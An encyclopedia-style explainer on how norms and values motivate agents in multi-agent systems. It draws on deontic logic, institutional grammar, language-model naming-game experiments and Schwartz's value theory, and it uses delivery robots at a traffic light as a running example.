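# Social norms and values as motivations in multi-agent systems

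## Agents, groups and reasons for acting

Social norms and values give members of a group two kinds of reason to act. A norm here is a group's rule that marks some conduct as obligatory, forbidden, permitted or recommended. A value is a lasting standard, such as safety or fairness, by which someone prefers some states of the world to others. A driver may stop at a red light because the law requires it, or because stopping makes a crash less likely. Most drivers would probably give both reasons, which is partly why people so easily confuse norms with values.

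Sociologists and philosophers have studied norms and values in human groups for more than a century. Since the 1990s, computer scientists have also been writing them into programs and robots that share a space and interfere with one another. To write the code, they have to define precisely what it means to act "because it's the rule", so their vocabulary is more exact. It fits people as well as machines.

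### Agents, states and actions

An agent is anything that perceives its situation and chooses among actions, such as a person, a program that trades shares, or a robot that carries parcels. A multi-agent system is several agents acting in one environment, where what each does affects the others. The survey *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines it similarly, as a population of decision-making agents in a shared environment. *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) describes how robots that work well enough alone can interfere with each other when they share a space. Their planned paths cross, one robot removes an object that another needs, and bottlenecks form. Some jobs, such as lifting a large object, may take two robots.

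A norm requires more than one agent. Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues (2013) point out in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* that the regular behaviour of an individual with no others to deal with is a habit, not a norm. A solitary robot could still rank some states of the world above others.

A state is a way the world can be at a moment, and actions lead from one state to another. In a diagram, each state is a dot and each action is an arrow from the state where it occurs to the state that results. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, separates controllable actions, which the agent chooses and performs, from uncontrollable ones, which come from the environment whatever the agent chooses. A self-driving car controls its own speed and steering but not the pedestrians, the weather or the other cars. So the agent has to anticipate uncontrollable actions when it chooses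 its own.

The map shows only what is possible. Norms and values add information about which arrows an agent may take and which dots are worth reaching. As a first approximation, a norm marks arrows, for example as forbidden, while a value ranks dots from worse to better. However, Sileno and Zurek (2026), in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, note that a norm can also require an outcome and that a value can also attach to a way of doing things.

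### Two robots at a crossing

Suppose several firms run delivery robots on the marked lanes of a business park. A traffic light stands where two lanes cross, and the park has a rule that all robots must stop when it is red. The robots' owners care about safety, meaning no collisions, and punctuality, meaning parcels that arrive on time.

A robot reaches the line at a red light while another robot approaches in the other lane. The first robot can wait or go, and the outcome depends partly on what the other robot does.

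| State | The robot's action | What the environment adds | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the line, light red, other robot approaching | Wait | The other robot crosses and the light changes | At the line, light green, crossing clear |
| At the line, light red, other robot approaching | Go | The other robot brakes in time | Across and early, after a near miss |
| At the line, light red, other robot approaching | Go | The other robot does not brake | Collision, both parcels late |
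| At the line, light green, crossing clear | Go | Nothing | Across, slightly late |

Two robots with different designs are in that first state, where the light is red. One, the rule robot, removes every action that the park's rule forbids before it compares any plans. This removes "go" and leaves "wait", so the robot waits. Its program does this without estimating the chance of a collision.

The other robot, the value robot, has no instruction about red lights in its program. It predicts where each action could lead and ranks the resulting states, putting safety ahead of punctuality. It waits at a red light because only going through it could end in a collision.

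Two robots are stopped at a red light. Both comply with the norm, because an agent complies whenever its conduct fits the norm, whatever its reason. An observer could see the difference in their reasons only in other circumstances. Early on a Sunday, the light is red, the lanes are empty and both robots can see a long way in each direction. The rule robot still waits. The value robot goes, because waiting would make it less punctual without improving safety. On another day, a power failure has put the light out and another robot is coming fast from the left. The value robot waits, but nothing in the rule robot's program now forbids it to go, and unless it has some other safeguard it may drive into the crossing.

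Each robot is oversimplified. A robot with only the rule would be useless for deliveries, because when the light turned green it would have no reason to cross rather than wait. Similarly, in Sileno and Zurek's model, all acceptable actions are equally good for an agent with norms but no values. When an agent has both, the norms determine which actions are acceptable, and the agent looks for the most valuable of them.

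The rule robot is also artificial because its program treats the rule as a physical barrier. A concrete barrier stops a vehicle, but a red light, as Sifakis observes, signals a prohibition and leaves the road open, so an agent can drive through it and perhaps be penalized. Sifakis also allows for an agent that knowingly breaks a norm because other goals have priority, and in that case the norm still applies.

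Values matter a good deal when no rule determines what an agent should do. Sifakis describes a factory delivery robot that has taken packages to the wrong places because of faulty sensors, so the other machines and the human supervisors no longer trust it. The robot can request a check of its sensors, offer to make test deliveries, or ask people to verify its next deliveries. It chooses by weighing time, energy and the urgency of the deliveries still waiting.

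### What motivation means for a program

A program's motivation is whatever in its decision procedure makes it choose one action over another. In everyday speech, "motivation" also suggests wanting something and feeling that want, but this definition requires neither. The value robot's ranking is a motivation in this sense, and so is the step in the rule robot that removes "go", even though that step is a filter.

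Luck and d'Inverno (1998), in *Motivated Behaviour for Goal Adoption*, reach a similar idea by observing that the same stimulus does not always produce the same response. If nothing outside the agent has changed, the difference must lie in its internal state, and they attribute it to the agent's motivations. Following the philosopher Aaron Sloman, they identify a motive by its role in processing, not by the form in which the program stores it.

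They also separate motivations from goals. A goal specifies a state of affairs to bring about, while a motivation is the reason for having that goal. In their example, greed is the motivation and robbing a bank is a goal that greed may produce. Their formal model gives each motivation three parts: its kind, a number for its strength, and a marker for whether that strength is fixed or variable. Hunger, for instance, grows while the agent goes without food and falls when it eats. The agent keeps a store of possible goals and adopts the set that would best serve its motivations at their current strengths. Using this model, one could build a delivery robot with a fixed strength for safety and a variable strength for punctuality that rises as the deadline approaches. "Reach the north gate by noon" would be one of its goals, and "wait at the line" an action on the way there.

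Motivations in this model are more like values or bodily drives than rules. The wider meaning of "motivation", which includes the rule robot's filter, is more useful for comparing norms with values because it does not assume that only preferences can move an agent.

None of this requires a robot to feel anything. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) makes this point using the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of intentions as parts of plans that organise action and guide deliberation. Attributing such states to a machine explains how the system is organised and does not imply that it has human-like desires. Likewise, saying that the value robot "prefers" the safer state means that its procedure ranks that state higher and that the robot acts on the ranking.

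Artificial intelligence researchers were slow to take up this topic. *A survey of motivation frameworks for intelligent systems* (2011) found much more work on how a machine can achieve a goal than on how and why it should acquire one. The gap has taken a new form in agents built on large language models, which are programs that learn from vast amounts of text to produce text. An engineer can point to the line of code that makes the rule robot stop, but most conversational agents have no such line. According to *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (2026), whatever motivation they have is implicit in their prompts (the written instructions they start from) or in fine-tuning (further training on selected examples). *Governance by Design* (2026) argues that two agents with identical software will come to behave differently if they work for different people, because each agent's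 memory and conversation history take on the implicit values of the person it serves. If so, reading such an agent's instructions will not be enough to tell what motivates it.

### Where the contrast comes from

In 1895 the French sociologist Émile Durkheim described norms as the "casting mould" of individual action, a phrase that Neumann (2008), in *Homo Socionicus*, uses to introduce the sociological tradition that made norms central. The American sociologist Talcott Parsons then linked norms to values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), Parsons held that a society's norms embody its common values, and that people absorb both from childhood until conformity becomes a need of their own. Sociologists call this process internalisation, and where it succeeds, external penalties are unnecessary. Norms and values should then rarely conflict, because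 people already prefer what society expects. The evidence does not fit this account well. Richard LaPiere reported in 1934 that Americans' widespread hostility to Chinese people did not match the tolerant treatment LaPiere saw in practice. In 1969 Warner and DeFleur found that discriminatory behaviour depended mainly on what people believed society demanded, and less on what they personally thought right, so the two can evidently differ.

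Computer scientists took up norms for a more practical reason: they needed to manage traffic among robots. Shoham and Tennenholtz had in mind a Stanford project to fill a building with about a hundred mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. No programmer could foresee every encounter, and negotiating at each one would take up most of the robots' time. Shoham and Tennenholtz therefore proposed "social laws" that all programmers would build in beforehand, such as keeping to the right of the path. At junctions, their more elaborate traffic law gives priority to the robot that arrives first or, in a tie, to the one travelling along a column of the grid. Plans that break the law are ruled out from the start, so the robots cannot choose to disobey. Later researchers wanted agents that could. *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and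 Verhagen, 2006) defines a normative multi-agent system as one whose agents can decide whether to follow the explicitly represented norms. Such agents need some basis for deciding, which brought the question of motivation into the field. The paper also cites the sociologist Göran Therborn's distinction between acting because one wants to do the right thing and acting to bring about an end.

Values entered these systems mostly as labels that programmers attached to options, and agents began to reason with them only later. Mercuur, Dignum and Jonker (2019), in *The Value of Values and Norms in Social Simulation*, built simulated people with values, with norms or with both. In the combined version, some agents always followed the norm while others always followed their values. Montes, Osman and colleagues (2023), in *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents*, distinguish norms, which apply to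 the society of agents as a whole, from values, which reside in each agent. Agents subject to the same norm can therefore have different priorities. In the business park, for example, a courier of hot meals and a carrier of laboratory glass would stop at the same red light but rank safety and punctuality differently. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models such differences mathematically by representing a society with several value systems and assigning each agent to one of them.

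### One kind of motivation or two

Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, reviewed 281 papers on making language technology behave in socially desirable ways. They found that researchers often either did not specify whether they were calling a behaviour desirable on the basis of values, norms or moral judgements, or confused that basis with the behaviour itself.

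This may just be untidiness, or norms and values may differ less than the two robots suggest. Sifakis lists compliance with traffic regulations among the things a car's value system might weigh, along with safety, comfort and efficiency. If a norm is only that, the rule robot is a value robot with one very heavily weighted value. One could also write the value robot's ranking as a rule that obliges it always to take the top-ranked action. But the two robots act differently at the empty crossing, and an account that treats them as the same has to explain why.

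The question is whether norms and values are two kinds of motivation or one, and what follows when they diverge. An agent may be unable to satisfy both, the members of a group may no longer believe in its rules, and an observer who sees only a robot standing at a red light may be unable to tell whether a norm or a value motivates it.

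## What a regulative norm is

The park's red-light rule is a regulative norm because it governs what agents do under stated conditions. Other rules, which the philosopher John Searle called constitutive, have the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, "a raised hand counts as a vote" makes a movement of the arm something that can decide an election, without requiring or forbidding anyone to raise a hand. *Governing Governance* (2017), a dissertation on the design of institutions, illustrates Searle's idea with money: a piece of paper that counts as money gives whoever holds it the power to buy things.

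The easiest way to tell a regulative norm from a constitutive one is by what happens when someone does not follow it. A robot that drives through a red light has broken the park's rule, whereas a committee member who raises a hand after the chair has closed the vote has broken no rule and has simply not cast a vote. Regulative norms also usually deal with conduct that was possible before the norm existed. Robots could stop at lines before the park had a rule about it, but nobody could vote before some rule defined what a vote was.

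Regulative norms depend on constitutive norms to define their terms. Mellema, Jensen and Dignum (2020), in *Social rules for agent systems*, give the example of an electric bike, which normally counts as a bike under Dutch traffic law. If the law reclassified it, its riders might have to wear helmets even though the helmet rule had not changed. The crossing rule likewise needs agreement on what counts as a delivery robot and how close to the line a robot must halt to count as having stopped.

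### The parts of a norm

Crawford and Ostrom (1995), in *A Grammar of Institutions*, break such rules into as many as five parts. The crossing rule has all five if the park adds a fine.

| Part | What it settles | The crossing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | Whom the rule applies to | Delivery robots in the park |
| Deontic | Whether they may, must or must not | must |
| Aim | The action or outcome | stop at the line |
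| Conditions | When and where the rule applies | when the light is red, |
| Or else | The penalty for breaking it | or else the park fines their owners. |

Crawford and Ostrom classify statements by the parts they contain. They call a statement with all five parts a rule. Without the "or else", it is a norm, and without the "must" as well, it is a shared strategy. For example, "delivery robots in the park stop at the line when the light is red" is a shared strategy because it describes what the robots do without giving them a duty.

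Rules and norms are hard to distinguish in this scheme. According to *The Grammar of Institutions* (2008), a critique of the scheme, one can always assume some "or else" except where behaviour is mere routine. Even if the park fined nobody, owners whose robots ran red lights would get angry calls. One can keep the distinction by counting only penalties that somebody has the job of imposing, which excludes the angry calls. Either way, the crossing rule is regulative because of its deontic and doesn't need a penalty.

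Frantz and Siddiki (2020), in *Institutional Grammar 2.0 Codebook*, revised the scheme and gave constitutive rules their own grammar. The voting rule has an entity that the rule creates (a vote), a property that makes something a vote (a raised hand) and a function that connects them ("counts as"), but no actor with a duty. According to *IG Parser* (2025), which describes software for encoding rules in this grammar, such statements can be written, spoken or only observed in practice, and they can come from a formal decision or an informal agreement.

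### Obligation, prohibition and permission

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation and permission. It can start from obligation alone and define the rest. Let O p mean "it is obligatory that p", where p describes some conduct or outcome, and let ¬ mean "not". Then:

- p is forbidden when O ¬p holds: it is obligatory that p does not happen.
- p is permitted when ¬O ¬p holds: there is no obligation to avoid p.
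- p is optional when neither O p nor O ¬p holds.

So "robots must stop at red" and "robots must not go at red" are the same norm if stopping and going are the only choices. The standard system explains O by dividing possible outcomes into acceptable and unacceptable. Something is obligatory if it happens in every acceptable outcome, forbidden if it happens in none, and permitted if it happens in at least one. The system also assumes that at least one outcome is always acceptable, so nothing can be both obligatory and forbidden.

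That assumption causes a problem when a norm covers what to do after a breach, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains. Suppose robots in a park must stop at red, must not sound an alarm if they stop, and must sound one if they fail to stop. A robot then runs a red light. In the usual formalization, the first two norms together make silence obligatory, while the third norm and the breach make the alarm obligatory. This is a contradiction in the logic, even though a park could sensibly adopt all three norms.

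A program also needs a default for acts that nobody has explicitly permitted or forbidden. The park, for example, may never have told robots whether they may use the side gate. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, worked out rules for two defaults, one where an act is permitted until somebody forbids it and one where it is forbidden until somebody permits it. They consider the stricter default more reasonable for sensitive acts, such as sharing certain information about a user, and the looser one more reasonable for walking or sitting.

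Their dialogue agent checks norms only after it has a plan, to see whether it may carry the plan out. If a user tells it that it *must* share some health information with the user's children, the agent treats this as permission to share it if such a plan comes up, but not as a reason to make the plan. This works as a safety check, but it leaves out the part of an obligation that gives the agent a reason to act.

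### Must and should

The standard system has a single operator for obligation, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says can be read as "it ought to be", "it should be" or "it is obligatory". These differ in ordinary speech. A waiter might say that customers should leave a tip but do not have to.

Suppose the park recommends that robots slow down when they cross on green, in case somebody steps out. A logic whose one operator, O, means "it is obligatory that" has no symbol for this recommendation. If the rulebook includes "O slow", crossing at full speed is forbidden, because an obligation forbids whatever is contrary to it. If the rulebook leaves "O slow" out, slowing down is merely optional, like playing a tune. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic* reads the operator as "it is obligatory that" because reading it as "ought" would lose the connection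 to what is permissible.

In *Must I Do What I Ought?*, McNamara answers no and offers a model of both "must" and "ought". The model keeps the division into acceptable and unacceptable outcomes and ranks the acceptable ones. An agent must do what it does in all the acceptable outcomes, and ought to do what it does in the best of them. At the crossing, the robot stops at red in every acceptable outcome. In some of them it later crosses on green at full speed, and in the better ones it crosses slowly. So the robot must stop at red and ought to cross slowly, but crossing on green at full speed is still permissible.

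The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* gives an example in which you have to return a friend's car by noon. The least you can do is return it with as much charge as it had, and buying your friend dinner as well is beyond the call of duty. If the outcome with the dinner ranks highest, the simple model implies that you ought to buy dinner. So to express a recommendation, the ranking has to leave out anything that would be nice but that the group doesn't recommend.

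Engineers have had a practical version of this distinction for decades. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997) defines the terms used in internet standards, which let programs written by strangers work together. MUST marks an absolute requirement, MUST NOT an absolute prohibition, and MAY an option. SHOULD means there may be valid reasons to ignore the item in particular circumstances, but anyone who does so has to understand and weigh the full implications first.

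SHOULD in this sense is slightly stronger than McNamara's "ought". In McNamara's model, a robot can skip the recommended slowing down for no reason and still do nothing wrong. Bradner's definition adds a small obligation to consider the matter first. A courier that is running late and can see that the crossing is empty may have a good reason to keep its speed. A robot whose programmer never read the recommendation has no such reason, even if it behaves the same way. An observer therefore cannot conclude from one fast crossing that a robot ignores the recommendation.

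### Norms, conventions and habits

Not all regular behaviour comes from a norm. Mellema and colleagues use the example of people who keep to the right on a pavement. Someone who does this without thinking has a habit, and nobody minds if that person drifts left one day. Keeping right becomes a convention when people do it because others do. They follow the philosopher David Lewis, who required that everyone conforms, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform as long as the others do, and that all of this is common knowledge. A convention needs no enforcement, because people who walk on the left bump into others.

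Keeping right becomes a social norm if people come to think it is proper. Someone might then keep right even on an empty street in the middle of the night, much as the rule robot waits at the empty crossing. The penalties also change. If someone stops mid-pavement to greet a friend, passers-by may tell the pair to move aside even if nobody collides with them.

Legal norms have an authority that sets formal penalties, and they apply whether or not anyone else complies. Moral norms rest on a person's own values, so a person can hold one that nobody else in the group shares. Mellema and colleagues mention Dutch people living abroad who think wearing a bike helmet is needlessly cautious, although the society around them thinks it responsible. Such a private conviction is not yet a regulative norm, which in the sense used here requires a group.

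One kind of norm can turn into another. When the Netherlands raised the speed limit on some motorways from 120 to 130 kilometres an hour, many drivers kept to 120 for a while, although the legal norm no longer applied.

### When a group has a norm

Writing down the rule "robots must play a tune at noon" does not by itself give the park that norm. A legal norm exists only if someone with the authority adopts it. The best-known account of social norms comes from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri. In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), she says a social norm exists if enough members of a group know the rule and prefer to follow it on two conditions. They must believe that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation), and that enough others think they ought to follow it and may be ready to punish them if they do not (a normative expectation).

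Because the preference is conditional, a norm can exist even when hardly anyone follows it. People who would use the bins in a clean park may drop their rubbish in a littered one. The normative expectation also separates a social norm from a convention in Lewis's sense, which requires only that people want to match what others do.

The definition suits people, because we can ask them about their beliefs, but it is hard to apply to animals or language models. Anagnou and Salge (2026) object in *In Search of Machine Normativity* that a definition based on human psychology can only cover norms that work the way human norms do. They propose a definition based on behaviour, adapted from research on animals. Under it, a group has a norm if its members behave in a regular way, if they maintain that regularity through how they treat one another, and if similar groups could have settled on something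 else.

Each part has a test. The first is whether the members' behaviour becomes more alike. The second is to remove the means by which agents affect one another's stakes, where a stake is anything an agent acts as if it cares about. If the regularity then disappears, the agents were maintaining it. If it persists, it still counts if the group maintained it earlier, as with people who have internalised a norm. The third is to run the same system many times from similar starting conditions and see whether it settles on different behaviours.

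The second test excludes animals in a dry landscape that all drink at the only water hole, since the landscape explains their behaviour. The third excludes some cases in which agents put pressure on one another. High-frequency traders, for example, compete to be milliseconds faster than their rivals. A new cable between Chicago and New York cut the round trip for a signal from 16 to 13 milliseconds, and microwave links soon cut it to 8.5. The traders force one another to speed up, but traders in every such market race towards the same limit, so Anagnou and Salge do not count the result as a norm. They contrast it with sharecropping in India, where landowner and labourer divide the harvest. Researchers surveyed more than 300 villages and found that neighbours nearly always divided it the same way, but another village with similar soil and rainfall might divide it differently.

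### Running the tests on a naming game

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 agents, each group running on a single language model, play a naming game. Randomly paired agents each chose one of ten letters. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. The prompt contained an agent's last five interactions and an instruction to maximise its own points, but did not mention a group. Agents were not rewarded for agreement across the whole group, but groups settled on a single letter with all four models, and by round 15 with three of them.

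The game clearly passes the first test. Anagnou and Salge judge that it also passes the second, because agents interact, have points at stake and can make one another lose points. They infer this from the game's design, which is weaker evidence than removing the points and seeing whether agreement collapses. Agreement might survive, since Flint Ashery and colleagues mention other experiments in which language models reached consensus without any incentive.

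The winning letter varied from run to run, so the game also passes the third test, though narrowly. Some letters won much more often than others, even with models whose agents had no significant preference at the start. A version with only two letters, Q and M, shows how this can happen. Agents running on Llama 3.1 first chose M 50.8 percent of the time, which is not significantly different from half. After a match they almost always kept their letter, and after a mismatch they almost always switched. But an agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M went back to M 84.8 percent of the time, while an agent with the same history but the letters swapped went back to Q only 45.1 percent of the time. Asymmetries like this accumulate over repeated meetings until M wins.

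The result also depends on the options. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, groups systematically settled on A because nearly every agent preferred it from the start, so their agreement is not a norm under the third test.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, then varied group size but kept the payoffs and the memory. They used eleven pairs of words, such as "short" and "tall". Because running thousands of language models at once would cost too much, they recorded how likely each of four models was to choose each word given every possible memory, then simulated agents that chose with those probabilities.

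The larger the group, the more often the same word won. With GPT-4o and the pair "White" and "African", for instance, "African" won 62.6 percent of runs at the smallest of four sizes they compared and all of them at the largest. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That threshold was as low as two agents for Llama with "short" and "tall", and about ten thousand for Qwen with "Black" and "White". An equation for very large groups explains why:

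dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

Here xₖ is the share of agents whose memory is k, and Pₖ(i, j) is the chance that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. The first term counts agents leaving memory k, and the double sum counts those arriving. The equation is deterministic. In a small group, a few lucky matches early on can tip everyone towards either word, but in a very large group luck averages out, so groups that start alike end up alike.

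Anagnou and Salge conclude that above the threshold the shared word is no longer a norm, since it fails the third test. This is odd, because an agent in a group of 20,000 has the same reason to match its partner as an agent in a group of 24, and loses the same 50 points when it does not. Both groups would have a convention under Lewis's definition, if we set aside its requirement of common knowledge. Flint and colleagues also found that for some pairs of words, the losing word would be stable if a whole large group were already using it. Anagnou and Salge do not count such alternatives, because no group reaches them from the same start. Their third test therefore depends partly on a group's history, so two groups can behave identically today even though only one has a norm.

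The behavioural definition also leaves out obligation. These tests can detect that a group has settled on a letter, but not whether its members treat that letter as obligatory or only as recommended. They cannot detect permissions at all, because a permission need not make anyone's behaviour more regular. A rule that most people break fails the first test, though it may still exist by Bicchieri's definition. Conversely, the naming game probably contains no social norm in Bicchieri's sense, because the points are enough to explain why an agent tries to match, and nothing in the set-up gives the agent a belief about what the others think it ought to say.

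The crossing rule fits neither definition if we look only at the robots. The rule robot has no beliefs about what other robots expect of it, and it would keep stopping at red even if the park abolished every fine. The norm exists among the people who run the park and own the robots. They adopted the rule, expect one another to build it into their machines, and would complain about an owner who did not.

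## What a value is

If the park abolished its red-light rule, the norm would be gone, but the robots' owners would still care about safety in the loading bay, on the public road and anywhere else their robots might hit something. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz (1994), in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations in this way, differ in importance and guide how a person or group lives.

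Schwartz found wide agreement among researchers on five features of values. A value is a belief, concerns desirable end states or ways of behaving, holds across situations, guides how someone chooses and judges, and has a rank among that person's other values. Security and independence have all five features, while thirst and a liking for blue ties do not.

According to Schwartz in *Basic Human Values* (2006), two of these features also separate values from norms. Norms usually refer to specific actions or situations, and they are not ranked by importance as a person's values are. The second contrast is weaker than the first, since legal systems do rank norms, placing a constitution above a statute.

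### Ten values in a circle

Schwartz derived ten main types of value from three requirements that every society has to meet: the biological needs of individuals, coordination between people, and the survival of groups. Conformity, for instance, comes from the last two, because interactions and groups go well only when people restrain impulses that would hurt others.

| Value | What it aims at | Examples from the survey | Side of the circle |
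|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Equality, protecting the environment | Self-transcendence |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one often deals with | Helpful, honest | Self-transcendence |
| Conformity | Restraint from acts that would upset others or violate norms | Politeness, obedient | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Humble, devout | Conservation |
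| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Social order, national security | Conservation |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Authority, wealth | Self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Ambitious, capable | Self-enhancement |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Enjoying life | Between its neighbours |
| Stimulation | Excitement and novelty | Daring, a varied life | Openness to change |
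| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Creativity, freedom | Openness to change |

The rows follow the order of a circle, so self-direction is also next to universalism. People can easily pursue neighbouring values together, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. For example, someone working for personal success has less time for people who need help, and someone who keeps to inherited customs gives up some novelty. The circle also predicts how values correlate with other variables. If voting for the left correlates most with universalism and least with security, its correlations with the other values should fall step by step along both sides of the circle from universalism to security.

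In Schwartz's original survey, people rate each of 56 specific values as a guiding principle in their lives, from 7 (of supreme importance) down to 0 (not important) and −1 (opposed to my values). Schwartz preferred rating to ranking because a person may hold two values equally important, and because people can use a rating to show that they reject a value. Because people use rating scales differently, they first choose their most and least important values to anchor the rest. The European Social Survey uses a shorter questionnaire, in which people rate how much each of 21 statements is like them.

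Between 1988 and 1993, 25,863 people in 44 countries completed the longer survey. Most of the samples were teachers or students, and all came from literate cultures. Researchers in 18 countries added values that they thought the list had missed, but these fell within the existing types. The number ten has no special significance, because Schwartz regards the borders between types as convenient cuts in a continuum. *Refining the theory of basic individual values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divides the same circle into 19.

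People's values are also stable, at least over the periods researchers have checked. *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy* compared the same people's answers in two rounds. Their scores on the four sides of the circle correlated at .71 to .78 between rounds.

### Values as scores over states

A program needs a more exact definition of a value than "safety matters". Building on Schwartz, Montes and colleagues give an agent one criterion per value for ranking any state of the world. In the simplest version, a value v is a preference relation over states, where x ≽ᵥ y means that state x is at least as good as state y by value v. A graded score fᵥ(x), from 0 for complete neglect of the value to 1 for perfect compliance, holds more information. An action promotes v if it leads to a state with a higher score, and demotes v if it leads to one with a lower score.

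The score has to suit the setting. Montes and colleagues suggest that an agent could grade economic equality by the Gini index, a standard measure of how unequally a group shares its wealth. Gender equality would need one score at work, based on pay and promotion, and another at home, based on who does the housework.

A value system adds the relative importance of the values. The usual way to do this is to give each value a weight w and add up the weighted scores:

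U(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + …

The scores below are invented. They cover the two values from the crossing, safety and punctuality, for three states in which a robot might end up. The carrier of laboratory glass gives safety a weight of 0.7 and punctuality 0.3, and the courier of hot meals does the reverse.

| State | Safety | Punctuality | Total for the glass carrier | Total for the meal courier |
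|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across on green, slightly late | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Across on red and early, after a near miss | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Collision, both parcels late | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both robots rank the states the same way on safety and on punctuality, but they differ on which state is best overall. The top two states switch places when the weight on safety passes 0.4. A collision ranks last under any weights because it is the worst state on both values.

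A robot that goes on red cannot be sure that the other will brake, so a ranking of states is not enough to decide what to do. If the meal courier multiplies each total by its probability, going is worth 0.82 times the chance that the other robot brakes, while waiting is worth 0.72 for certain. The courier should therefore wait if the chance of a collision is more than about one in eight.

Weights are only one way to express importance. Montes and colleagues rank values by priority, and the value robot in the first example put safety ahead of punctuality. Under a strict ranking, no gain in punctuality can make up for any loss of safety. Every trip carries some risk, so this robot would never leave its depot. Montes and colleagues also propose thresholds, which avoid this problem. The agent pursues each value to a satisfactory level, and sets that level higher for the values it cares about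 more.

Schwartz's survey measures something like the weights but not the scores, so two people can both rate equality at 7 and still disagree about which of two societies is more equal. Researchers can use scores to grade norms by their outcomes, and can estimate weights from people's choices.

### Goals, needs, attitudes and tastes

Montes and colleagues treat a value as a permanent goal. A robot with the goal "reach the north gate by noon" can drop it at noon, whether or not it got there, but an agent that values safety still has to avoid making things less safe after it has reached a very safe state. Schwartz also calls values goals, though nothing a person does could complete the goal of being safe or free.

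Needs and desires come and go; thirst, for example, ends with a drink. A smoker may badly want a cigarette and still rate health far above pleasure, because the smoker does not judge how to live by that craving. Schwartz traces many values back to needs, but such a value is a need put into a form that people can discuss, compare with other aims and use to judge one another.

Attitudes concern particular things. *Balancing novelty and familiarity*, a paper on tourism, adds that people's attitudes differ mainly in direction and extremity, whereas their values differ in importance. One attitude can draw on several values. In 2002–3 the European Social Survey asked more than 35,000 people whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Schwartz reports that people who gave more importance to conformity and tradition tended to agree less, and those who gave more importance to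 universalism and hedonism tended to agree more.

In the formal account, a score from 0 to 1 can represent a mere taste as easily as a value. A programmer could add one for the blueness of ties, for example. The requirement that a value hold across many situations has to exclude this score, since a liking for blue ties applies mostly to ties. The difference between a taste and a value is therefore one of degree, and a designer who judged cars, kitchens and other people's clothes by how blue they were would be a borderline case.

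### Honesty and fair procedure

Some values seem to concern conduct more than outcomes. Schwartz's definition allows for "modes of conduct", and 26 of the 56 items in the original survey are adjectives, such as "honest", that describe how a person behaves.

Suppose two robots need the last free charging point. In one case they draw lots and the first robot wins. In the other, an attendant gives the first robot the place as a favour to its owner. Either way, the first robot charges and the second waits. If these outcomes are the same state, a ranking of states cannot favour the fair draw.

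The usual remedy is to treat the past as part of the state. Montes and colleagues let an agent evaluate a state together with the events that led to it, so "charging after a fair draw" can rank above "charging after a favour". In the 2023 version of their proposal, agents can also use values to evaluate actions and plans directly.

Including histories in states can greatly increase the number of states. A robot that makes 20 yes-or-no choices on a trip has more than a million possible histories, even if they all end at the same gate. But a designer rarely needs the full history. Adding one marker for "has told a lie on this trip" only doubles the number of states.

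The marker also has to specify whose lies count. An agent that wanted as few lies in the world as possible might tell one lie to prevent five others. Most people would not call that agent honest, so the marker should record the agent's own lies.

This remedy also lets a state record whether a robot has ever run a red light, so a preference over histories can work like a norm. We therefore cannot conclude that norms and values are different kinds of motivation just because norms mark actions and values rank states.

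### Valuing conformity and tradition

Someone who values conformity prefers states in which people keep norms. For Schwartz, conformity and tradition both mean subordinating oneself to expectations that others impose. The expectations involved in conformity come from people such as parents, teachers and bosses and may change, while those involved in tradition come from the past and are fixed. The version with 19 values includes "conformity-rules", an even purer case of valuing norms, which means compliance with rules, laws and formal obligations. *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* (Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of paying the full fare even when one could get away with not doing so.

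Valuing obedience to norms is different from the norms themselves, and either can change without the other. When the Dutch motorway limit went up, the norm changed, but a driver who valued keeping the rules could drive faster and value it as much as before. Conversely, a passenger who rates obedience at −1 still owes the full fare like everyone else.

So conformity fits the distinction between norms and values. It is the value of keeping norms, much as safety is the value of avoiding collisions, and it is weighed against other values. A value robot that gave some weight to keeping rules would wait at the empty crossing on Sunday, just like the rule robot, but it might go if it were carrying urgent medicine.

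The case does refute the simpler idea that norms come from society and values from inside the individual. The value of achievement, too, is defined as success by social standards. *What Kinds of Value Motives* distinguishes values that people hold as personal preferences from values they hold as standards their culture prescribes, so one person may value wealth for the pleasure it brings and another because society approves of it. Similarly, Schwartz argues that benevolence gives people an internalised reason to cooperate, while conformity leads them to cooperate to avoid bad consequences for themselves.

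### What a ranking leaves out

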